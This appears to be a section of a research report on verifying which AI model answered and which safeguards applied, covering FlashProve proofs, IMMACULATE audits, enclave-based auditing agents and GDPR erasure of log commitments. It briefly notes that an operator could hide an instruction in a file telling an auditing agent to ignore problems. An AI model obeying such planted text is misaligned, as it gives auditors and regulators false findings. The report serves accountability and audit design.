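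The researchers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with 400 billion parameters and public weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving | About 110 tokens a second on one H100, a data-centre GPU |
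| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Download of the commitment, once per checker | 6.5 MB |
| Checking one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with an ordinary run | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, and the proof covers only those. The proving speed also depends on batching requests. Razzaq reports 111 tokens a second for a batch of 24 requests, which takes nearly four minutes, but only 17 tokens a second for a single request. The comparison with ordinary runs is slightly uneven, because the proofs used 4-bit weights while the ordinary runs used 8-bit weights on eight GPUs.

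Proving every answer would add more than 70 times an operator's usual GPU time, and a million requests of this size would produce almost 19 terabytes of proofs. But FlashProve makes its proofs after the model has answered, so an operator could wait to prove an answer until somebody disputes it. The operator would then have to keep the weights of every retired model for as long as disputes could arise.

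The limit of 1,024 tokens per request is a bigger obstacle for chat records. The HIV question and its four-paragraph answer would fit, but a long system prompt could use up all 1,024 tokens on its own.

FlashProve also proves a slightly different statement from the example. The checker is usually the user, who already has the prompt and answer, so the proof hides only the weights. For a regulator who isn't allowed to read the conversation, the proof would also have to hide the prompt and answer behind their commitments. This should add little work, since a few pages of text are tiny compared with billions of parameters.

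Claude, Anthropic's model, helped build FlashProve. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the team found Claude's choices hard to audit, so they wrote the main security guarantees (completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge) as proofs that a computer can check, using the language Lean. The slower of the two verification programs is written in Lean, and the team proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The faster one is written in C++ and agreed with the Lean program on every test proof.

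Pogorelec notes the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so people still have to compare them by hand. The software that produces the proofs hasn't been formally verified. That matters less for soundness, because the verification program should reject a false proof whatever produced it, but a bug in the proof-producing software could leak the weights.

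Earlier systems were far slower. According to Constantin, the only previous proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by noze, cites a 2025 preprint that reports 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on one processor core, though that model has a fiftieth of Maverick's parameters. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also describes a system for providers to prove their answers without revealing the model, but it worked only with whole-number arithmetic, which is inefficient on GPUs. In August 2026 the start-up Attestable announced a system with a much longer limit of about 16,000 tokens. It still converts the matrix multiplications to whole numbers, which the company calls a temporary limitation.

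Anthropic describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress". Neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy the system, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*.

### Random audits with IMMACULATE

An operator that swaps models to save money has to do it often, so an auditor can catch it by checking a small random sample. *IMMACULATE*, from February 2026, uses this approach. The provider has committed to its model and to the scores behind each answer. The auditor sends requests that look like any other user's, then identifies itself after receiving an answer and demands a proof for that answer.

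For the proof, the provider reruns the answer with the full-precision model, forcing it to pick the same tokens, and measures how far its scores are from the committed ones at each step. The proof can't require an identical rerun because GPUs round numbers slightly differently from run to run, and one changed token can change the rest of the answer. These rounding differences rarely produce a large distance. For Llama 3 70B, only 0.017% of the distances were above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 1.7% when the provider used 8-bit arithmetic to save compute and 11% when it substituted the 8B model.

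The researchers flagged an answer if it had too many large distances. They tested four models on questions about mathematics and general knowledge, and the ranges below cover three sets of questions:

| Promised model | 8-bit answers caught | Smaller model's answers caught | Loss of normal speed | Time for the audit rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 5.3–9.7% | 42–99% | 0.3% | 400 times an ordinary run |
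| Qwen3-32B | 1.3–3.6% | 96–97% | 0.3% | 400 times |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.0–5.0% | Not tested | 0.9% | 900 times |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3.0–10.3% | Not tested | 1.0% | 800 times |

Catching 1% of bad answers is enough to expose a cheating provider if the auditor runs many audits. If a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of at least one catch. To avoid accusing honest providers, the researchers propose ignoring up to three flags in a day's 3,000 audits. A cheating provider then has at least a 30% chance of being exposed each day, and more than a 99.99% chance over a month. The researchers estimate a false alarm rate below one in 100,000, but they extrapolated this figure because no honest answer in their tests triggered an alarm.

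The paper presents its auditing as working "without trusted hardware", but the prototype ran the audit step inside an Intel TDX enclave, an isolated area of a processor. The experiments therefore show that the statistical test works and that logging adds little overhead, but not how long a zero-knowledge proof of the same comparison would take. As a rough guide, FlashProve could prove 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens in under eight hours on one H100, though for a simpler statement and a different model.

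IMMACULATE protects users' privacy well because the auditor never sees anyone else's conversations. It receives only the answers to its own prompts, the commitments, the distances and the proof, without access to the model's weights.

The audits provide no evidence about the answer the employee received on 1 December. If the operator used another model for one answer in a million, 3,000 audits would have at most a 0.3% chance of detecting the switch, even with a perfect test. The method also fails if the operator can recognise the auditor's requests. A user could ask for a proof of a particular answer, but only until the operator deletes the logged scores, which the paper allows after a set period.

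### An isolated processor that reads the records

Some questions are too vague for a mathematical proof. For example, an auditor may want to know whether an answer encouraged self-harm. Nobody can write that as an equation, so a person or a program has to read the text.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) uses an AI agent running in an enclave to prove facts about a record without disclosing it. The processor keeps the enclave's memory separate from the rest of the computer, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The processor also hashes the enclave's software at start-up and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This process, called remote attestation, lets an outsider confirm what software is running by comparing the signed hash with a hash of the published version.

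If an operator used the system for its records, a session would go like this:

1. The operator signs a ticket that limits the number of questions, for example to 40, and the number of times the agent may consult the records for each question, for example to 50.
2. The agent starts in the enclave, and the processor signs a report on its software.
3. The operator hashes every file, hashes the list of hashes, and signs the result.
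4. The auditor checks the processor's report and asks a question.
5. The agent reads the files it needs and compares each with the list. If one doesn't match, the session ends.
6. The agent answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error" and signs the answer, which the operator also signs.

The agent and the operator both keep a hash chain of everything the agent asked for and received. The agent's reasoning goes into a longer report that only the operator can decrypt, but the operator could produce it in court.

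Rowstron tested the system on the code of 21 published computer science papers, treating the code as private. The agent checked five properties of each, such as whether the code implemented the system in the paper. As a control, Rowstron also gave it code from a different paper, and the system correctly told the matching code from the wrong code. Doing so is fairly easy compared with judging a chatbot's answers, and the test didn't involve any conversation records.

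Users have to trust that the chip manufacturer keeps its signing keys safe and its enclaves secure, and that the agent's published software does what it appears to do. In the prototype, the agent also sends parts of the data to an outside language model such as Gemini or GPT, so another AI company can read them and might see the HIV question in the example record. Rowstron describes a version that runs a small model inside the enclave instead, but the small model reasons less well. GPUs with enclaves may eventually remove that compromise. They also slow computation much less than proofs do, and *IMMACULATE* cites a slowdown of about 20% on an H100.

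The owner of the data could also fool the agent with an instruction, hidden in a file, to ignore problems. Rowstron considers it infeasible to block such instructions without making the audits worse. The hash chain preserves evidence of the trick for a later dispute, but it doesn't stop the agent from giving a wrong answer. Chat logs would be particularly risky for the agent to read because they contain many instructions to AI systems, some from users trying to get around safeguards.

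The file hashes stop the operator from swapping records during a session, but not from preparing a false set beforehand. The agent would therefore also have to check the records against a commitment the operator published earlier.

### Proving which safeguards applied

Different safeguards need different proofs. If the model learned during training to refuse certain requests, that behaviour is part of its weights, so the statement about the example record already covers it. The statement also covers the system prompt, because the model receives that prompt with the user's question.

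A filter is usually a separate classifier with its own weights. To show that the filter let the HIV question through, the operator would have to commit to the classifier and prove that its score for the committed prompt was below the committed threshold of 0.80. This requires another proof of inference and a range proof for the comparison. These proofs should take much less computation than proving the answer, since classifiers are often far smaller than chatbots.

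A small open-source project called lean-tee offers something close to this for rules written as ordinary programs. According to its page on Reservoir, a directory of Lean software, a policy program decides whether to allow a submitted action, and the software issues a receipt that records which program ran, its inputs and its result. The program runs inside SP1, a system that produces a cryptographic proof of whatever it executes, so a regulator can check the receipt without trusting the operator's server or an enclave. The page's examples are a compliance check, a vote and a trading rule. These are simpler than an AI filter, although the policy version in the example record might include some rules of this kind.

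A receipt proves that the program produced a given result from the inputs it received. An operator could give the program a harmless prompt instead of the real one, or get the result "block" and send the answer anyway. To rule this out, a checker has to match the receipt's inputs to the committed prompt and its result to the refusal flag. A user who saved the conversation can then confirm that the committed prompt and output are the real ones.

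### A filter can run correctly and still fail

All these methods establish that a particular computation took place, but not whether it was any good. If the classifier gives a message about self-harm a score of 0.30 because the user wrote in slang, the filter lets it through, and the proof that the score was below 0.80 is still valid. An operator could even set the threshold to 1.00, so that the filter ran on every request but blocked almost nothing.

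To find out whether a filter works, someone has to test it on examples, including ones written by people trying to get past it. A commitment makes such a test more useful because an outside evaluator can test the filter behind a particular commitment, and the operator can later prove that it used the same filter for a real request. Pogorelec points out that evaluators currently can't confirm that the model they tested is the one people are using. Even with such a proof, the test results apply only to the kinds of request the evaluator tried.

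### What repeated answers reveal

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that its statement is true, but that alone can expose private information. If the operator proves to the new employer that a prompt mentions HIV, the employer learns that sensitive fact without reading the prompt.

Several harmless-looking answers can be just as revealing. An auditor who asks whether a user identifier is below 50 million, and then halves the remaining range with each further question, will soon know the whole number. At most, this takes:

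| Field | Possible values | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal flag | 2 | 1 |
| Policy version | About 50 | 6 |
| Filter threshold | 101 | 7 |
| Time, if the day is known | 86,400 | 17 |
| Time, if only the year is known | 31.5 million | 25 |
| User identifier | 100 million | 27 |

Rowstron limits this leak by capping the number of questions. Each answer is one of four possibilities, so it reveals at most two bits, and 40 questions reveal at most 80. That protects a 256-bit key or a model's weights, but not the fields of an AI record, because 27 questions are enough to find a user identifier. The cap also applies to each session separately, so auditors can learn more by holding several sessions or sharing their answers.

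The time an answer takes can reveal information too. A quick "false" may mean the agent found nothing relevant to read. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, for example 20 minutes, but didn't build this into the prototype.

The operator can refuse to prove statements that are too specific, but refusing can reveal information. If it proves that 99 prompts don't mention HIV and declines for the hundredth, the auditor can guess that the last one does. It is safer for the operator and the auditor to agree on a short list of questions before either looks at the records, and to ask the same ones about every record.

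## Erasure and data protection law

Auditors rely on a commitment because the operator can't take it back, but this may be a problem for the employee in the running example. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask an organisation to erase their data, and a question about an HIV test is very personal data. The operator can delete the prompt from its own servers, but it can't delete a hash that a transparency service, an archive or a blockchain has already copied.

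### What operators have to log

The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system becomes risky or changes substantially, and help its provider and users monitor it.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the people who verified the result and any input that led to a match, so a hash of the matching photograph would presumably not be enough. Article 12 also doesn't require hashes, commitments or any other protection against tampering.

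Articles 19 and 26 of the Act require providers, and the organisations that use their systems, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems:

| High-risk AI systems | Logging and retention duties apply from |
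|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Sharif's Agent Audit Trail draft gives the old date of August 2026 for the start of the logging duty. The postponement entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, about three weeks before the date on the draft's current version. Sharif also attributes the six-month minimum for keeping logs to Article 12, which contains no retention period.

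A general-purpose chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system, so the operator in the example may have no duty under the Act to log the HIV question. But the Act also lets the EU's AI Office require operators of the systems it supervises to retain any data needed to check compliance, so the operator could still be ordered to keep the question.

### Where the conflict lies

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand that an operator erase their data if, for example, the operator no longer needs it or relied on consent that they have withdrawn. This right does not cover data that the operator is legally obliged to keep or data needed for legal claims. An operator could therefore refuse to delete a log that is still within a compulsory six-month retention period, or a conversation that is evidence in a lawsuit.

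So logging duties and erasure rights can mostly coexist, because the duty to keep a log eventually ends. But a published commitment can last indefinitely. In ten years the operator may have no reason to keep anything about the HIV question, while copies of its hash remain in archives the operator doesn't control.

### What the European Data Protection Board says

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the data protection authorities of the EU countries. It adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* on 7 July 2026. Blockchains have the same problem with permanence, and the Board doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR.

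The Board prefers to keep personal data off the chain, and to store at most a proof that the data exists. It considers several ways of disguising the data:

| What is on the chain | Status while the secret exists | After the operator deletes the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted data | Personal data | Unreadable until someone breaks the encryption, or if the key has already leaked |
| A salted or keyed hash | Personal data | Nobody should be able to link it to the original, provided the hash function holds and the salt or key never leaked |
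| A perfectly hiding commitment | Not stated separately | "Useless" once the original data is gone too |

For a Pedersen commitment, the secret is the random value *r*, which the Board calls the witness. Once both *r* and the data are deleted, nobody can use the commitment to recover the data or to recognise a copy found elsewhere.

Hashes without a salt or key give the weakest protection. The Board writes that, in general, they should not count as sufficient for personal data on a public blockchain.

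The Board distinguishes salted hashes from commitments, although a salted hash is also a commitment. The relevant difference is how long the erasure lasts. Deleting a salt works for as long as SHA-256 conceals its input, which nobody can guarantee for the life of an archive. If the commitment is perfectly hiding, erasure does not depend on that guarantee.

The guidelines are not entirely consistent about hashes. One paragraph lists keyed hashes among the better forms to put on a chain, but a later one advises against recording personal data there in "clear text, encrypted or hashed" form because it is so difficult to erase. That warning does not mention commitments, which looks like a mild preference for them over hashes of any kind.

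### Logs that are not blockchains

Most AI logs are not blockchains as the EDPB uses the term, meaning shared ledgers with copies held by many participants. Parts of its guidelines do not cover a blockchain that one organisation runs for itself, though the EDPB says its protective measures could be useful there too. The GDPR still applies to personal data, whatever the technology.

How much of the advice on blockchains applies to these logs should depend on who holds copies. If the log exists only in the operator's database, the operator can delete entries along with their hashes, though this leaves a gap in the hash chain. Once a transparency service or an independent archive has the entries, the operator is in the same position as someone who has written to a blockchain. The warning about plain hashes also applies, because a guess at the hashed data is no harder to test against a hash from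 an archive than against one from a blockchain.

Agent Flight Recorder uses a public blockchain, but publishes only a 32-byte Merkle root for each batch of events. The guidelines do not discuss Merkle roots. A person probably could not be recognised from a root alone, because testing a guess against it requires the hashes of everything else in the batch. Individual leaves might identify someone, however, and operators give them out in inclusion proofs.

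The Board also says that organisations should use a public blockchain only if one of their purposes requires public access. An AI operator could probably justify publishing roots, because outsiders need them to detect a rewritten log. It would have more trouble justifying public access to a separate hash for every prompt.

### Personal data for one reader but not another

While the salt exists, a salted hash might be personal data for everybody, or only for those who could use the salt. The EU's highest court considered a closely related question in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025.

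The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU's agency for failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for comments. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without telling the commenters that it would. Some commenters complained, and the European Data Protection Supervisor found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them.

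The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone (*The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data*, 2025). If Deloitte couldn't identify the commenters, the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte. But the SRB could identify the commenters when it collected the comments, so it had to tell them who would receive the data, even if Deloitte couldn't identify them.

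The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the Board applies its reasoning to the GDPR. A salted hash of the user identifier is personal data for the operator, which has the salts, but may well not be for a stranger with no access to them. By the court's reasoning, the operator would still have to tell users at the start if auditors were going to receive their records, even with their names hidden.

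The court also held that a personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it, with no need to analyse its content, purpose or effects. Many prompts contain such opinions.

### The draft guidelines on anonymisation

The EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) on the same day as the blockchain guidelines. The public could comment until 30 October, according to Berlin's data protection authority (Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte, 2026), so the final text may differ.

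The draft follows the court in treating anonymity as relative, so the same data may be anonymous for one party and not for another. The chance of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice. Several of the draft's points would make it hard to call a log of commitments anonymous.

Data can identify a person without naming them if it distinguishes them from others in a way that makes different treatment possible. In one of the Board's examples, websites send an advertising company pseudonyms derived from visitors' devices. The company never learns who the visitors are, but it can follow them from site to site, so the pseudonyms identify them. A keyed hash of a user identifier has a similar effect if it stays the same across that user's records, even if nobody can reverse it.

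The relevant readers can include colleagues, rogue employees, investigative journalists and criminals, depending on who might receive the data. The EDPB warns against assuming that any of them would lack a motive to identify people. It also says that a contractual ban is not equivalent to a legal one, so an auditor's promise not to identify anyone would help only alongside technical protection.

In another example, a media company shares data with a public authority. Only the company has the extra information needed to identify the people in the data, and the law forbids the authority from breaking in to take it. The data is therefore anonymous for the authority. But the company's network security is out of date, and it has had break-ins before. Criminals who intercepted the data could plausibly steal the extra information too, so for them the data isn't anonymous. An operator that publishes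 salted hashes and stores the salts on a poorly secured server is in much the same position.

If the salts leaked, the operator would have to reassess whether the published hashes were still anonymous to anyone, and might have to report a data breach.

These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws that included the postponement of the AI Act's duties. The package would also write into the GDPR that information isn't personal data for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The Board's draft is stricter. Data indirectly becomes personal for the sender too if the sender is reasonably likely to pass it on and the recipient may well be able to identify people. Negotiations over the GDPR amendments, including the concept of personal data, were still under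 way in mid-July 2026, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *Guidelines on the Anonymisation of Personal Data* (2026).

Even under the proposed definition, the operator would have to treat its commitments as personal data while it held the openings. The new definition would mainly help auditors, archives and transparency services that never receive the openings.

### The Federal Trade Commission

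The United States has no general federal right to erasure, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) mostly considers whether companies describe hashing honestly. In a 2012 post, Ed Felten warned companies against calling hashed data anonymous, since a computer could hash every possible Social Security number in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee.

FTC staff repeated the warning in July 2024 in a post titled *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous*. They argued that a hash can harm people even if nobody reverses it, because companies can use it to recognise the same person repeatedly. In one case they cited, the FTC had alleged that the online counselling service BetterHelp sent its users' hashed email addresses to Facebook, which could match them to its own members and so learn who had sought counselling.

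An operator that advertised its log as anonymous because it hashed the user identifiers would be making a claim that FTC staff have twice rejected. The staff posts are not binding rules, and they were about plain hashes of identifiers, so they don't settle how the FTC would regard a salted hash whose salt no longer exists.

### Erasure by destroying the opening

If the operator can't remove a commitment, it can destroy what people need to open it. Reilly builds the draft register of AI systems around this idea, under the name "Erasure-Compatible Permanence". Applied to the prompt in the example record, it would work like this:

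1. The operator destroys the prompt and its salt in every copy it controls, including backups.
2. It adds an erasure record to the log. This gives the number of the affected record, the name of the erased field, the time and the reason, but not the identity of the person who asked.
3. It leaves the old commitment in place, so the Merkle tree and the hash chain still verify.

In Reilly's worked example, a company discovers that entry 4127 of its register contains a value it must erase. It destroys the value and its salt, and records the erasure as entry 5140. Nobody can then open the erased field, but someone checking the register in 2034 can still confirm that entry 4127 existed before an incident recorded in entry 5102, and that the field was there and hadn't changed.

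The new employer may draw conclusions from the erasure record alone if it shows that somebody had a prompt from 1 December at 14:03 erased. Reilly recommends grouping the separate notices about people's data requests when there are so few that their timing could identify someone, and grouping erasures in the same way would be sensible.

Reilly doesn't claim that this satisfies the law, and writes that the question is unsettled in every jurisdiction he knows of. The Board's guidelines partly answer it for the EU. They allow an organisation to meet an erasure request by making on-chain data effectively anonymous, provided it deletes any other data that could reasonably help identify the person. The Board warns that this is difficult in practice. Reilly similarly advises operators to keep fields likely to contain personal data out of the register altogether.

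### Whether a copy of the salt survives

Two statements about erased values in Reilly's draft seem to conflict. Reilly warns in the section on erasure that a commitment to a value with few possibilities "remains guessable after erasure", but accepts in the section on security that nobody can test guesses without the salt.

How well erasure works depends on whether any copy of the salt survives. If every copy is deleted, even the refusal flag is as well protected as a long prompt. Anyone who holds a remaining copy needs at most two hashes to find the flag. The warning about erasure is therefore too broad when every copy is gone, but fair when an operator misses one.

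There are many places to miss one:

| What survives the erasure | What its holder can do |
|---|---|
| A backup of the salts without the values | Test guesses at the erased field |
| The master key from which the operator derived the salts | Recompute the salt, then test guesses |
| The single HMAC key for the whole log | Test guesses at the erased field directly |
| An auditor's disclosure response, with the value and salt | Read the value and prove to others that it is genuine |
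| Enough trustees' shares of a Pedersen opening | Rebuild the opening |

The two rows about keys are the most awkward for an operator. If it destroys a master key to erase one person's prompt, it also loses the salts for everyone else's, unless it has first stored those salts separately. A single HMAC key is worse, because destroying it makes every remaining hash in the log impossible to check. Fresh random salts avoid both problems, because the operator can destroy them one at a time.

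When trustees hold shares of an opening, the operator depends on them for part of the deletion. If any two of three trustees can rebuild the opening, at least two must delete their shares.

Reilly acknowledges that erasure does not affect what an auditor has already received, and that only a contract can govern that copy. This is a good reason to open as few fields as possible, because every disclosure creates another copy of a salt.

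Pedersen totals can also preserve an opening, though less obviously. In the example with two refusals, the random values were 5 and 2, and the operator opened the total as 2 with the random value 7. Suppose the operator later erases the second record's opening but keeps the openings of the first record and the total. Subtracting 5 from 7 recovers the erased random value, 2, and subtracting the first record's flag, 1, from the total of 2 recovers the erased flag, 1. As long as somebody can do these subtractions, the commitment isn't useless in the Board's sense.

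### A fingerprint that outlives the data

Sharif instead has the operator replace the deleted record with a "tombstone", which keeps the record's identifier, its time and its links to the previous record. The tombstone also includes the type of action the record described, and when and why the operator deleted it. Sharif writes that this removes all personal data from the record.

Changing the record breaks the hash chain, because the next record contains the hash of the original. The tombstone stores that hash so that checking software can accept the break. This reveals little extra, since the same hash is already in the next record.

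The content fingerprint, the plain hash of the whole action, is a bigger problem. Sharif recommends keeping it in the tombstone if the original record had one, so that people can still verify after erasure that particular content existed.

Suppose the employee asks for the HIV conversation to be erased, and the operator deletes it but keeps the fingerprint. The new employer couldn't guess four paragraphs of prose. But if someone leaked a complete copy of the conversation, including any reasoning that the fingerprint covered, anyone with access to the tombstone could hash the copy and confirm it was genuine.

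For short actions such as a sanctions check, a reader could identify the customer without a leak, because they could still test customers' names against the fingerprint after the erasure.

The fingerprint therefore still lets people recognise erased data, which the Board expects a good erasure to prevent. On a public chain, a plain hash of personal data would usually fail the Board's test even before anyone asked for deletion. Sharif describes tombstones as compatible with the GDPR, but that claim looks weak for any tombstone that retains a fingerprint of personal data. A secret salt would have solved the problem, because the operator could have destroyed the salt along with the content. But then nobody could have used the fingerprint to prove what the content was, and Sharif wants to keep that ability.

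The other parts of the tombstone may also identify someone. It keeps an exact time and a place in the session, so anyone who can tell from the neighbouring records whose session it was can also tell whose record the operator deleted.

### What later audits lose

After an erasure by Reilly's method, an auditor can confirm that a record existed by a certain date, that it had a certain set of fields, and that the rest of the log is intact, but can't learn what the erased fields contained. In the Board's words, an anonymised transaction has "lost all its semantics" and remains only so that people can verify other transactions.

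The loss is smaller if the operator erases only some fields. Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 records to check the refusal rate, and the operator has erased 30 of them completely. If 20 of the other 970 are refusals, the rate in the sample could be anything from 2% to 5%. If the operator had erased only the prompts, outputs and user identifiers, the auditor could still have counted every refusal. But the remaining fields must not identify the person, and an exact time may do so.

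Erasure also gives a dishonest operator a better excuse than claiming to have lost the salt. The operator could destroy the opening of a damaging record and cite an erasure request that nobody made. The erasure record includes a reason but can't identify the person, so most auditors can't check with them. A regulator with the power to demand the original request could check whether it exists, and auditors can at least count erasures and look for clusters around an incident.

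Some evidence survives erasure if the operator creates it beforehand. A zero-knowledge proof that the filter's score for the HIV question was below the threshold can still be checked after the prompt is gone, because checking it takes only the proof and the public commitments. The operator can't produce such a proof after the erasure, so FlashProve's approach of waiting to prove an answer until somebody disputes it fails for any conversation that the user has had erased.

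Erasure also removes evidence that the person requesting it might need. If the employee later claims that the chatbot gave harmful advice, the operator can no longer open the commitment to show what the chatbot said. The employee could guard against this by saving the conversation and its salt before making the request. Anyone who obtained that copy could open the commitment, but the employee would decide who received it.
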